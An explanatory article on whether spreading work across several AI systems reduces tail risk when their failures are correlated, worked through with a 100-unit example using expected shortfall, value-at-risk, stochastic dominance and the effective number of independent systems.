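# Does using several AI systems reduce tail risk when their failures are correlated?

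## What does it mean to spread work across AI systems, and what is tail risk?

Diversification means dividing an exposure among several risks instead of placing all of it on one. An insurer that covers houses in many towns rarely pays for all of them in the same year, and an investor with shares in many companies rarely sees them all collapse together. According to the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, a glossary for banks and their supervisors, diversification reduces risk as long as the holdings are not perfectly correlated, which roughly means that they don't always rise and fall together.

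Organisations that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) can give all of it to one system or use a mix, meaning several AI systems that each do a stated share of the same work. They use a mix in the hope that if one system fails badly, only part of the work will be ruined. The aim is to reduce tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses (the "tail" is the thin far end of a probability curve). A firm can budget for a system that gets one answer in fifty wrong every day, because the cost is predictable. It is harder to cope with a system that works for months and then mishandles everything for a day, and a second system helps only if it keeps working on that day.

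### Why two names may mean one base model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build general-purpose AI in stages. They first train a base model on huge quantities of text, images or sound for weeks or months, which gives it a broad store of general knowledge. They then train it further for particular uses. Finally, they combine one or more models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software to make an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Separate companies can do separate stages, and because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, a company has good reason to start from another company's model.

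A provider is the company whose model or service the customer uses, so the number of providers can differ from the number of base models. For example, the software company Cursor presented a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its base model is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Cursor trained further on code and realistic programming tasks. A customer who divided programming work between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 would have two providers but one base model, and might not know it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor left Kimi out of the launch and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted references to it. Lee Robinson of Cursor replied that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model.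 That figure measures computation, and someone would have to test the two models side by side to learn how many failures they share.

Something similar has happened with voice assistants. In January, Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple that Apple's next models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. In June, Apple presented five such models, all built on a common foundation, and arranged for the most capable to run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Google's own assistant also uses Gemini models. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, stresses that the two assistants are entirely separate. They are separate as products, but they can still fail on the same request.

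*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* describes how AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can all fail on the same input when they share a base model. Their agreement then looks like confirmation. The risk is highest in that case but remains when the base models differ, because they often learn from overlapping data and have similar designs. A group of agents therefore has at most as many independent systems as base models, and may have fewer.

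### Dividing the work, keeping a backup, taking a vote

Suppose a company has two AI systems and 100 customer complaints to answer. It can send 50 complaints to each system, so that only one system handles each complaint. It can send all 100 to one system and keep the other as a backup in case the first breaks down. Or it can add a third system, send every complaint to all three, and use the majority answer.

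People describe all of these as "using several models", and researchers also group them together. The survey *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (Ashiga, Jie and colleagues, 2025) treats routing, cascades and combining outputs, which includes voting, as kinds of "ensemble". In routing, software divides the work by picking one model for each query. A cascade, as described in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one when confidence is low. This is close to a backup, except that low confidence triggers the switch instead of a breakdown.

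The arrangements differ in which failures harm the company. When the work is divided, every failure does damage, but only to the failing system's share. With a backup, the company loses nothing until both systems fail, provided someone notices the first failure. A system that returns confident wrong answers may give no sign of trouble. A majority vote goes wrong when most of the voters make the same mistake. Voting among three systems also costs more, because the company pays for three answers to every complaint. *SWRouter* (2026), a routing method for long conversations, chooses one model instead of running many, partly to avoid that expense.

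The finance theorem applies to divided work. An investor who puts half her money in each of two shares earns the average of their returns. Similarly, a company that gives half its work to each of two systems loses the average of what it would have lost by giving all the work to one or all of it to the other. The theorem ranks such averages by second-order stochastic dominance, an ordering that everyone who dislikes risk accepts. Backups and votes fall outside the theorem because they change which failures cause a loss instead of averaging losses. Routing does divide work, but it fits the theorem imperfectly because a router that picks the most suitable model for each query does not keep to shares fixed in advance.

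Real projects mix these arrangements. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment process with 44 AI agents. One group divides the work by asset class, with one agent forecasting returns for each. Another 21 agents each build a whole portfolio from those forecasts, then criticise and vote on one another's proposals. Before any of this, a single agent classifies the state of the economy, and every forecasting agent relies on that classification. If it is wrong, the error affects all of their forecasts, however many agents share the later work.

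### The 100-unit example

The loss is the harm from failures in one period, such as a day or a month, counted as a positive number, so smaller is better. It is a random quantity, which means that nobody knows its value in advance, but each possible value has a probability. The mean loss is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The variance, a common measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean.

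In a simple example, there are 100 units of work per period, and each system fails in 1% of periods, losing all the work assigned to it, and works perfectly in the rest. Real systems often fail only in part, but assuming total failure keeps the arithmetic simple. If one system does all the work, it has a 1% chance of losing 100 units in a given period, for a mean loss of 1 unit. If two systems split the work equally, 50 units are lost when only one fails and 100 when both do.

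If the failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the chance of the other's, both systems fail in 1% of 1% of periods, or 0.01%. Over 10,000 periods, the expected result is one double failure and 198 periods in which only one system fails. The expected total loss is 100 + 198 × 50 = 10,000, an average of 1 per period. If the failures are identical, both systems fail in the same 100 periods, and the total is again 10,000.

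The mean loss is the same however often the two systems fail together. If both fail with probability *q*, each fails alone with probability 1% − *q*, and the mean loss is 100*q* + 2 × 50 × (1% − *q*). The terms in *q* cancel, which leaves 1. Dividing work among equally reliable systems therefore doesn't change the average loss. A backup, however, would cut it from 1 to 0.01 if failures were independent and the switch to the backup always worked.

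### Joint failure and correlation

A joint failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same case or at the same time. In the example, its probability is *q*. Once the mean is known, *q* determines everything else about the mix. The variance, for instance, is 49 + 5,000*q*, which is 49.5 if failures are independent (half the single system's 99) and 99 if they are identical.

Correlation expresses the same dependence on a scale from −1 to 1. For two systems that either fail or do not, it is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In the example, it equals (*q* − 0.0001) / 0.0099. When failures are rare, even a low correlation can mean that joint failures are much more common than independence would imply. If both systems fail in 0.1% of periods, ten times the rate under independence, the correlation is still only about 0.09.

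When the failure rates of two systems are known, their correlation determines how often they fail together, and vice versa. Chen proved that for three or more systems, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the systems fail together. For example, suppose three systems each fail in 1% of periods and each pair fails together in 0.01%, so that every correlation is zero. If the three are fully independent, all of them fail together in one period in a million. But the same rates are also consistent with the third system failing whenever any two do, in which case all three fail together in one period in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

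Failing on the same case is also different from failing in the same period. Chen put the same questions to many models and counted the questions that every model got wrong. When work is split across systems, each complaint goes to only one of them. Shared weaknesses still matter, because a new kind of complaint, or a new trick for misleading AI systems, may turn up in both halves of the work in the same week.

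### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks use two measures of the tail. For a chosen share of periods, such as the worst 1%, value-at-risk is the loss at which that group begins, and expected shortfall is the average loss within it. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) defines value-at-risk at the 1% level as the lowest figure that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

In the example, value-at-risk makes the mix with independent failures look worse than the single system, although the mix is a hundred times less likely to lose everything. The single system loses something in exactly 1% of periods, so its value-at-risk is 0. The mix loses something in 1.99% of periods, and its value-at-risk is 50. The measure can also change sharply when the failure rate barely changes. If the single system failed in 1.01% of periods, its value-at-risk would jump from 0 to 100. Acerbi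 and Tasche object that value-at-risk ignores how bad the losses in the tail are, and their companion paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, adds that using it to manage risk may fail to encourage diversification.

Expected shortfall works better. Here it is the average loss over the worst 100 of the 10,000 periods. For the single system, each of those periods has a loss of 100, so the expected shortfall is 100. For the mix with independent failures, one period has a loss of 100 and the other ninety-nine have losses of 50, so the expected shortfall is 50.5.

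The exact definition of expected shortfall matters more for AI failures of this kind than for market prices. The Basel Committee defines it as the average of all losses exceeding the value-at-risk, while Acerbi and Tasche average exactly the worst 1% of outcomes. The two definitions give the same result when losses vary smoothly. In the mix with independent failures, however, the only loss above 50 is 100, so the Basel definition, read literally, would put the expected shortfall at 100 and show no benefit from mixing. Acerbi and Tasche's definition is the right one for losses like these, which take only a few distinct values.

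| | Chance of losing 50 | Chance of losing 100 | Mean loss | Variance | Value-at-risk, 1% level | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | 0 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Two systems, independent failures | 1.98% | 0.01% | 1 | 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Two systems, identical failures | 0 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |

If the systems fail identically, the mix has the same loss distribution as the single system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the concern that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. Two contracts for the same unaltered model would belong in the bottom row, even if the products had different names. Between independent and identical failures, each 0.1 percentage point increase in the probability of joint failure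 adds 5 units to the expected shortfall.

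## When is one risk less risky than another for everyone who dislikes risk?

In the 100-unit example, variance and expected shortfall both favour two systems with independent failures over a single system, but value-at-risk at the 1% level favours the single system. A company's choice of measure therefore partly determines its answer. In *Increasing Risk*, the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) looked for a comparison that doesn't depend on that choice. They asked when one random quantity is "more variable" than another with the same average, and started from four plausible answers.

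The riskier of two quantities could be defined as the safer one with noise added, the one with more probability in its tails, the one that every risk-averse person turns down, or the one with the larger variance, which was how most people compared risks at the time. The paper's main theorem is that the first three definitions pick out the same pairs of risks, while variance does not.

Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote about payoffs, where more is better. Reversing the signs gives the version for losses, as Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) explain in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*. Everything below concerns losses.

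### Noise, tails and people who dislike risk

Someone who dislikes risk would rather lose 50 units for certain than toss a fair coin between losing nothing and losing 100. Economists describe such a person by a curve that gives the harm they suffer from each possible loss. If the person dislikes risk, the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards or runs straight, so each further unit of loss adds at least as much harm as the one before. A straight line describes someone who is risk-neutral, caring only about the average loss. One risk is safer than another for everyone who dislikes risk if, on every convex curve, its expected harm is no higher than the other's.

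Under the definition by noise, a loss *Y* is riskier than a loss *X* if *Y* has the same distribution as *X* + *Z*, where the noise *Z* averages zero whatever value *X* takes. Replacing a certain loss of 50 with the coin toss adds noise of this kind, because the toss adds or subtracts 50 with equal chances. Only the distributions have to match, so there need not be a real source of noise that turns one loss into the other.

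To define risk by tails, Rothschild and Stiglitz introduced the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends without changing the average. Their version changes the probabilities of four values, lowering the inner two and raising the outer two. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) proposed a simpler three-value version in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, which moves probability from a middle value to one value on each side.

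### A spread worked out in numbers

One three-point spread turns the losses of the mix with independent failures into those of the single system. Over 10,000 periods, the mix is expected to lose nothing in 9,801 periods, 50 units in 198 and 100 units in one. The spread changes the loss of 50 to 0 in 99 of the 198 periods and to 100 in the other 99, so the total loss for those periods stays at 9,900 units. There are now 9,900 periods with no loss and 100 with a loss of 100, which is the expected record of the single system.

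The same step can be described as adding noise. Relying on one system gives the same distribution of losses as using the mix and tossing a fair coin whenever exactly one of the two systems fails, with the loss rising to 100 on heads and falling to 0 on tails. People who dislike risk would refuse the coin toss, so they all prefer the mix or are indifferent. This example assumes independent failures to keep the numbers simple, but a more general theorem covers correlated ones.

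The split need not be equal. If the two ends were 20 and 100, they would lie 30 and 50 units from the middle. To keep the average at 50, five eighths of the probability would have to go to 20 and three eighths to 100.

### The integral condition

If a second loss is riskier than a first, and a third is riskier than the second, the third ought to count as riskier than the first. A single spread is easy to recognise, but after several, the final distribution may no longer look like the original with its middle thinned out. Rothschild and Stiglitz therefore needed a test that compares only the first and last distributions.

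Their test uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value. Call it *F* for the safer risk and *G* for the riskier one, and suppose that all results lie between 0 and 1. For each value *y*, add up the difference between the two functions from 0 to *y*:

*T*(*y*) = ∫₀^*y* [*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)] d*x*

The integral condition requires that *T*(*y*) is never negative and that *T*(1) = 0. The second requirement makes the averages equal. The bounded range suits work of a fixed size, since a company that hands over 100 units can't lose more than 100.

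The expected excess of a loss *L* over a threshold *t* is the average amount by which *L* exceeds *t*, counting zero when it does not, or E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)]. For two losses with equal averages, the integral condition holds exactly when the riskier loss has an expected excess at least as large as the safer one's at every threshold.

In the example, the expected excess over 0 is the mean loss, which is 1 for both arrangements. Over a threshold of 50, it is 0.5 for the single system and 0.005 for the mix. Over 100, it is zero for both. Between these points each expected excess follows a straight line, so the mix is at least as good at every threshold. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, notes that for any two risks with finitely many possible values, it is enough to check the thresholds equal to those values. This check requires known probabilities,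 and estimating them from real failures is a separate statistical problem.

### Why the definitions agree

Every risk-averse person rejects or is indifferent to noise added to a loss, provided the noise averages zero whatever the original loss is. On a convex cost curve, increasing a loss raises the cost by at least as much as reducing it by the same amount lowers it. For any given original loss, the noise therefore can't lower the expected cost, by Jensen's inequality. The same is true after averaging over all possible original losses.

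If everyone who dislikes risk rejects one risk in favor of another, the integral condition follows, because some of these people have very simple preferences. One of them is unharmed by losses up to 50 units and suffers one unit of harm for each unit beyond that, so her expected harm is the expected excess over 50. There is a similar person for every other threshold. If all of them reject the first risk, its expected excess must be at least as large as the second's at every threshold.

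These simple characters also generate everyone else. Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes, proves the link between preferences and distributions by integrating by parts twice. Rewritten for losses that start at 0 and a smooth cost curve *c*, the result is:

E[*c*(*L*)] = *c*(0) + *c*′(0) E[*L*] + ∫ *c*″(*t*) E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] d*t*

Here *c*″(*t*) measures how sharply the cost curve bends at *t*, and it is never negative for someone who dislikes risk. Expected cost is a fixed amount, plus a multiple of the mean, plus a sum of expected excesses weighted by *c*″(*t*). If two losses have the same mean and one has the smaller expected excess at every *t*, its expected cost is no higher than the other's for anyone who dislikes risk.

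Rothschild and Stiglitz made a mistake in 1970 in the remaining step, from the integral condition back to spreads and noise. They argued that a finite chain of their four-point spreads could connect any two discrete risks that meet the condition. According to Abe, critics found the error in the 1990s and believed they could repair the original claim, until Deb and Seo produced a counterexample in 2011. The claim is true for three-point spreads, which Abe proves by moving probability among three values at a time until the distributions match. The central theorem still holds. Noise, unanimous preference and the integral condition all rank risks the same way, and so do spreads under the three-point definition.

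### Every threshold and every level

So far the two risks have had equal averages. Hadar and Russell (1969) and Hanoch and Levy (1969) worked out the general case, where the averages may differ. One loss dominates another by second-order stochastic dominance when everyone whose cost curve is convex and never falls would choose the first or be indifferent. The added requirement that the curve never falls means that nobody prefers a larger loss.

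One loss still dominates another exactly when its expected excess is no greater at every threshold. Actuaries call this stop-loss order, after a form of insurance in which the customer bears the loss up to a fixed amount, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest. The insurer's expected payment is the expected excess, so that payment is no greater for the dominant loss, whatever the deductible. *Simple geometric proof that comonotonic risks have the convex-largest sum* describes the order as representing "the common preferences of all risk-averse decision makers".

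Expected shortfall gives an equivalent test. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2008) prove in *Consistent Measures of Risk* that one risk dominates another exactly when its expected shortfall is no greater at every level. The comparison must hold for the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the worst 1%, the worst 10% and every other fraction.

The threshold test and the shortfall test agree because each can be computed from the other. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński derive this link from the theory of convex functions in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*. The expected shortfall in the worst fraction *p* of losses is the smallest value, over all thresholds *t*, of *t* plus the expected excess over *t* divided by *p*. For the worst 1% of the mix's losses, the smallest value occurs at *t* = 50 and is 50 + 0.005/0.01 = 50.5, which matches the figure found earlier by direct averaging.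 If one loss has a smaller expected excess than another at every threshold, all of these sums are smaller, so its expected shortfall is smaller too. A similar formula gives the expected excess from the expected shortfall.

### Why value-at-risk can rise

Dominance does not directly determine which of two losses is more likely to pass a given threshold. The expected excess over *t* adds up the chances of passing *t* and every higher figure. One loss can therefore be more likely than another to pass *t* and still have the smaller expected excess over *t*, if it is sufficiently less likely to pass much higher figures.

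This happens in the example, where the mix is more likely than the single system to lose something but far less likely to lose more than 50. Value-at-risk depends on chances of this kind, and its verdict changes with the level:

| Worst fraction of periods | Expected shortfall, single system | Expected shortfall, mix | Value-at-risk, single system | Value-at-risk, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
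| 0.1% | 100 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 50.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.5% | 66.7 | 50.3 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The mix's expected shortfall is never larger than the single system's. Its value-at-risk is lower than the single system's at levels between 0.01% and 1%, then higher until just under 2%. Daníelsson and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If one risk dominates another, the dominating risk has the lower value-at-risk in the extreme tail, up to the first point where the two distribution functions cross, and the higher value-at-risk just beyond it.

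Value-at-risk matches a stricter ordering. If one risk's value-at-risk is no greater than another's at every level, its loss is no more likely to pass any threshold, and everyone who prefers less loss will accept it over the other, including people who enjoy risk. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. The mix fails that test because it loses something more often.

The definition of expected shortfall also matters here. Daníelsson and colleagues show that tail conditional expectation, the average of all losses at or above the value-at-risk, can contradict dominance. At the 1% level in the example, it is 1 for the single system, because the average includes every period, and about 50.3 for the mix. The single system therefore looks about fifty times safer, even though the mix dominates it.

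Some decision makers have good reason to care about one threshold. Suppose a contract imposes the same fixed penalty in any period with a failure, however small. The company's cost then jumps at the first unit lost and stays flat afterwards, so the cost curve isn't convex, and the single system is cheaper for this company. "Everyone who dislikes risk" therefore doesn't include anyone with such a contract.

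### Where variance falls short

Among risks with the same average, a dominant risk never has the larger variance, because squared distance from the average is itself a convex cost. But a risk with a smaller variance is not always dominant. The Princeton notes compare two lotteries, which can also be treated as losses. One gives 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances, and the other gives 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, and their variances are 5.000 and 5.607. Suppose a person suffers one unit of cost for each unit lost up to 3 and two for each unit beyond. Her expected cost is 4 for the lottery with the smaller variance and about 3.97 for the other, so she prefers the one with the larger variance even though she dislikes risk.

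Variance ranks risks reliably for some families of distributions. Guan and colleagues note that if both losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), comparing their means and variances is enough to tell whether one is less risky for everyone who dislikes risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought the restrictions needed for such results were "very severe". These restrictions are a poor match for AI systems that work well for months and then fail on everything at once.

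Variance can be badly misleading about tail risk. With 100 units at stake, one AI system might lose 20 in 5% of periods and nothing in the rest. Another might lose one unit in 99% of periods, nothing in 0.99% and all 100 in 0.01%. Each loses one unit on average. The first has a variance of 19 and the second only 0.99, although only the second can lose everything.

### Risks that cannot be ranked

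Neither of those two systems dominates the other. Someone who can absorb 50 units without harm prefers the system that never loses more than 20, but someone who can absorb only 10 prefers the system that can fail totally, because its expected excess over 10 is 0.009, compared with 0.5 for the other. The ranking by expected shortfall also depends on how much of the tail is averaged. In the worst 1% of periods, the system that can fail totally loses about 2 units on average, while the other loses 20. When the average covers less than about the worst 0.05% of periods, the system that can fail totally has the higher average loss, which reaches 100 in the worst 0.01%.

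The ordering is therefore partial, so it leaves some pairs of risks unranked. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if two risks with the same average fail the integral condition in both directions, some risk-averse person prefers the first and another prefers the second. More data on the systems won't settle such a case. The company has to decide how much worse it is to lose everything once than to lose a little many times. Comparing variances always gives a ranking when the averages are equal, but the formula for variance already fixes how heavily large losses count relative to small ones.

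A loss with a higher average can never dominate one with a lower average, because the people who must agree include those who are neutral about risk, and they always choose the lower average. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) derives this well-known condition from a diagram of expected shortages. A lower average isn't enough to dominate, since the tail may be worse.

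Guan and colleagues also show how to recognise a change for the worse when averages differ. Adding a cost or saving to a loss makes it worse for everyone who dislikes risk if, for every threshold, the addition is a cost on average over the periods when the original loss is at least that high. Suppose the provider of the single system offers a rebate of 0.1 units in every period without a failure but charges an extra 10 in every period with one. The deal costs 0.001 units per period on average and 10 in each period with a failure, so everyone who dislikes risk should refuse it, even though it saves money 99% of the time.

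A mix can't dominate a single system if its average loss is higher. If the second system fails in 1.1% of periods instead of 1%, an equal split has a mean loss of 1.05 units, compared with 1 for the better system alone, so it can't dominate that system however rarely the two fail together. Daníelsson and colleagues suggest comparing the spread by itself, which for losses means subtracting a fixed amount from the loss with the higher average so that the averages match, here 0.05 units per period. A cautious company might accept that much extra average loss to make total failure rarer, but a company indifferent to risk would not.

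## Does a mix still dominate a single system when failures are correlated?

A mix still dominates a single system when failures are correlated, provided that all the systems have the same distribution of losses when each does all the work alone, and that this distribution has a finite mean. Correlation then reduces the benefit of spreading the work, to zero if the systems' losses are identical, but can't make spreading the work harmful. A mix that dominates a single system may therefore be hardly any safer.

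### The proof

Let *X*₁ be the loss if the first system did all 100 units of work, *X*₂ the loss if the second did, and so on up to *X*ₙ. The company gives the systems shares *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ of the work, which add up to 1. If each system's loss is proportional to its share, the mix loses *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ.

Now take anyone who dislikes risk, with a convex cost curve *c*. By Jensen's inequality, in every single period,

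*c*(*w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ) ≤ *w*₁*c*(*X*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*c*(*X*ₙ)

Averaging both sides over all periods gives

E[*c*(mix)] ≤ *w*₁E[*c*(*X*₁)] + … + *w*ₙE[*c*(*X*ₙ)] = E[*c*(*X*₁)]

The last step works because the systems have the same distribution, so all the expected costs on the right are equal. The mix's expected cost to this person is therefore no higher than a single system's. Since *c* could be any convex curve, the mix dominates.

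The proof makes no assumption about whether failures are correlated. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the quantities are correlated, so each term on the right involves only one system. Joint failures affect only the left side, and the inequality holds in every period, whichever systems fail.

Suppose two systems split the work equally, a system that fails while doing all the work causes a loss of 100, and the harm to a person is the square of the loss. When both systems fail, the mix causes a harm of 100² = 10,000, the same as either system alone. When only one fails, the mix causes a harm of 50² = 2,500, while the two systems working alone would have caused 10,000 and 0, an average of 5,000. The mix therefore causes less harm than the single-system average when exactly one system fails, and the same harm otherwise. Correlation determines how often exactly one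 fails.

The coin toss that turned the mix with independent failures into a single system can be extended to any dependence between failures and any shares. Instead of dividing the work, the company could draw lots each period and give all of it to one system, with each system's chance of being chosen equal to its share. This lottery has the same loss distribution as a single system. Given which systems would fail in a period, its expected loss equals the mix's loss. Drawing lots therefore only adds noise that averages zero to the mix's loss, however often the systems fail together.

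Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove a related result about first-order dominance, a stricter ordering that everyone who prefers less loss accepts. Under the same two conditions, and with any dependence between the losses, a single system can be at least as good as the mix in this sense only if all the systems' losses are identical, which makes the two arrangements the same.

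The 100-unit limit guarantees a finite mean here, but some models of catastrophes have no finite mean, and real AI systems rarely have exactly equal failure rates. Spreading the work can increase the risk if the mean is not finite or the failure rates differ.

### When equal shares are best

*When Does Diversification between Two Investments Pay?* (Brumelle, 1974) begins from the intuition that a risk-averse investor diversifies when two investments have "some sort of negative interdependence". It recalls Paul Samuelson's example of buying shares in both a coal company and an ice company, since a cold winter helps one and hurts the other. The theorem's condition is much weaker, because two AI systems with the same loss distribution need only fail at different times occasionally. According to Chen and colleagues, Samuelson mentioned the exception for infinite means in 1967.

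Hadar and Russell (1971), in *Stochastic dominance and diversification*, expressed results of this kind in terms of dominance. They considered two independent prospects and left the harder case of dependent ones to a separate study. They found that when the two prospects have identical distributions, one can predict the exact split that every risk-averse person will choose.

That split is half and half, for a reason that also applies to many correlated systems. Systems are exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves all the joint probabilities unchanged. With two exchangeable systems, a 70/30 split has the same loss distribution as a 30/70 split. An equal split is the average of those two, so by the theorem it dominates both. With more systems, the same argument works by averaging over every way of assigning the shares. In the 100-unit example with independent failures, the expected shortfall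 in the worst 1% of periods is 70.3 for a 70/30 split and 50.5 for an equal one.

Adding another exchangeable system to an equal split never makes it riskier, by the same argument. The average loss of three systems is the average of the three possible pairs' average losses, and each pair's average loss has the same distribution. *Modeling and Comparing Dependencies in Multivariate Risk Portfolios* (Bäuerle and Müller, 1998) uses this result for insurance claims and credits it to Arnold and Villasenor.

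Equal shares are not always best, even when all the systems fail equally often. Suppose a company uses three systems that each fail in 1% of periods. Two of them share a base model and always fail together, while the third fails independently. If the company divides the work equally by product name, each system does a third, a failure of the shared base model causes a loss of 66.7 units, and the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of periods is 67. If the third system does half the work and the other two do a quarter each, the expected shortfall falls to 50.5, the same as for two independent systems with equal shares.

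The theorem is about dividing a fixed amount of work and does not support taking on more. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson argued that an insurer reduces its total risk by insuring a smaller part of each ship, not by insuring more ships. Suppose a company keeps 100 units of work on its first system and buys a second, independent one for another 100 units. The variance of its total loss doubles from 99 to 198, and its largest possible loss rises to 200. If it had instead divided the original 100 units equally between the two systems, the variance would have halved to 49.5.

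### How much protection correlation leaves

For two systems that each fail with probability *p*, the correlation *ρ* fixes the probability *q* that both fail. Score each system 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The covariance of the scores is *q* − *p*², and each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, so

*q* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the rate of joint failure under independence, and the second is the excess due to correlation.

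When one system fails, the chance that the other fails too is *q*/*p* = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). If failures are rare, this is close to the correlation *ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 the second system also fails in about half the cases where the first does.

For the 100-unit example, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation | Both systems fail | Some loss | Variance | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
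|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 1.891% | 54.45 | 55.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 1.495% | 74.25 | 75.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.901% | 1.099% | 94.05 | 95.05 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 |

The bottom row shows the figures for a single system. At a correlation of 0.5, the worst 100 of 10,000 periods include, on average, 50.5 with a loss of 100 and 49.5 with a loss of 50, so the expected shortfall is 75.25. At a correlation of *ρ*, it is 50.5 + 49.5*ρ*. Compared with a single system, mixing two independent systems reduces the average loss in the worst 1% of periods by 49.5 units, and a correlation of *ρ* removes a fraction *ρ* of that reduction.

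The chance of any loss in a given period falls as failures become more correlated, because failures that coincide affect fewer periods. A manager who counts bad days will therefore see fewer of them as the systems become more alike, but the losses on those days will be larger.

When failures are rare, negative correlation can barely improve on the top row, where failures are independent. If two systems each fail in 1% of periods, the best case is that they never fail together, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.01 and an expected shortfall of 50. Independence is already within half a unit of that. The coal company and the ice company can offset each other because each has good years when the other has bad ones, but an AI system that works as it should has no gain to offset another's failure.

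### The variance floor

With more than two systems, correlation puts a limit on what numbers can achieve. Take *n* systems with equal shares, where each would have variance *σ*² if it did all the work and every pair has correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, all divided by *n*²:

Variance of the mix = [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*

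The second part shrinks towards zero as the company adds systems, but the first part stays the same, so the variance can't fall below *ρσ*². *The Concept of Comonotonicity in Actuarial Science and Finance* (Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues, 2002) describes the two extremes for insurance. The variance of the average claim across *n* policies is *σ*²/*n* when claims are independent, but stays at *σ*² for any number of policies when all claims rise and fall together.

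They also work through a case in between, in which a fire insurer covers many houses. In one year out of three, a hot, dry summer makes fires more frequent and more severe. Given the weather, the houses burn independently. The variance of the average claim over *n* houses is 0.02 + 0.2344/*n*, where the 0.02 comes entirely from the weather. The correlation between claims on any two houses is only about 0.08. Even so, the average claim over a thousand policies has the same variance as it would over fewer than 13 independent ones, and increasing the number to a million would reduce the variance by almost nothing.

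That comparison gives a useful summary, the effective number of systems: how many independent systems would have the same variance as the mix. Setting *σ*² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*ρ*.

| Systems in the mix | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
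| 5 | 4.81 | 3.57 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 9.17 | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.17 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred systems provide less diversification than two independent ones, so a company with ten such systems gains almost nothing from buying ninety more. Replacing its ten systems with ten whose correlation is 0.1 would raise the effective number of independent systems from 1.82 to 5.26. Once a mix has more than a few systems, making them less alike usually helps more than adding others.

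### Identical losses are the worst case

If the distribution of each loss is fixed, the form of dependence that gives the total the highest variance is also the worst for everyone who dislikes risk. Actuaries call it comonotonicity. Losses are comonotonic if, whenever one is higher, none of the others is lower. If they also have the same distribution, they are always equal.

Dhaene and colleagues give the example of insurance that pays homeowners when a general index of property prices falls. Every policy depends on the same index, so selling more policies doesn't make the average payment any steadier. Ordinary insurance methods fail, so the insurer has to hedge in financial markets.

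Kaas, Dhaene and colleagues (2002), in *A Simple Geometric Proof that Comonotonic Risks Have the Convex-Largest Sum*, found a proof simple enough for a classroom. It becomes simpler still in terms of deductibles. Suppose an insurer covers a company's total loss above a deductible *d*. It could instead sell a separate policy for each system, with deductibles that add up to *d*. The separate policies always pay at least as much in total, because under the single policy an unused deductible on one system helps to absorb the loss on another:

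max(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − *d*, 0) ≤ max(*x*₁ − *d*₁, 0) + … + max(*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ, 0)

For example, suppose two systems each cause a loss of 50 units when they fail. A single policy covers both with a deductible of 60, while separate policies cover each with a deductible of 30. If one system fails, the single policy pays nothing and the separate policies pay 20. If both fail, each arrangement pays 40.

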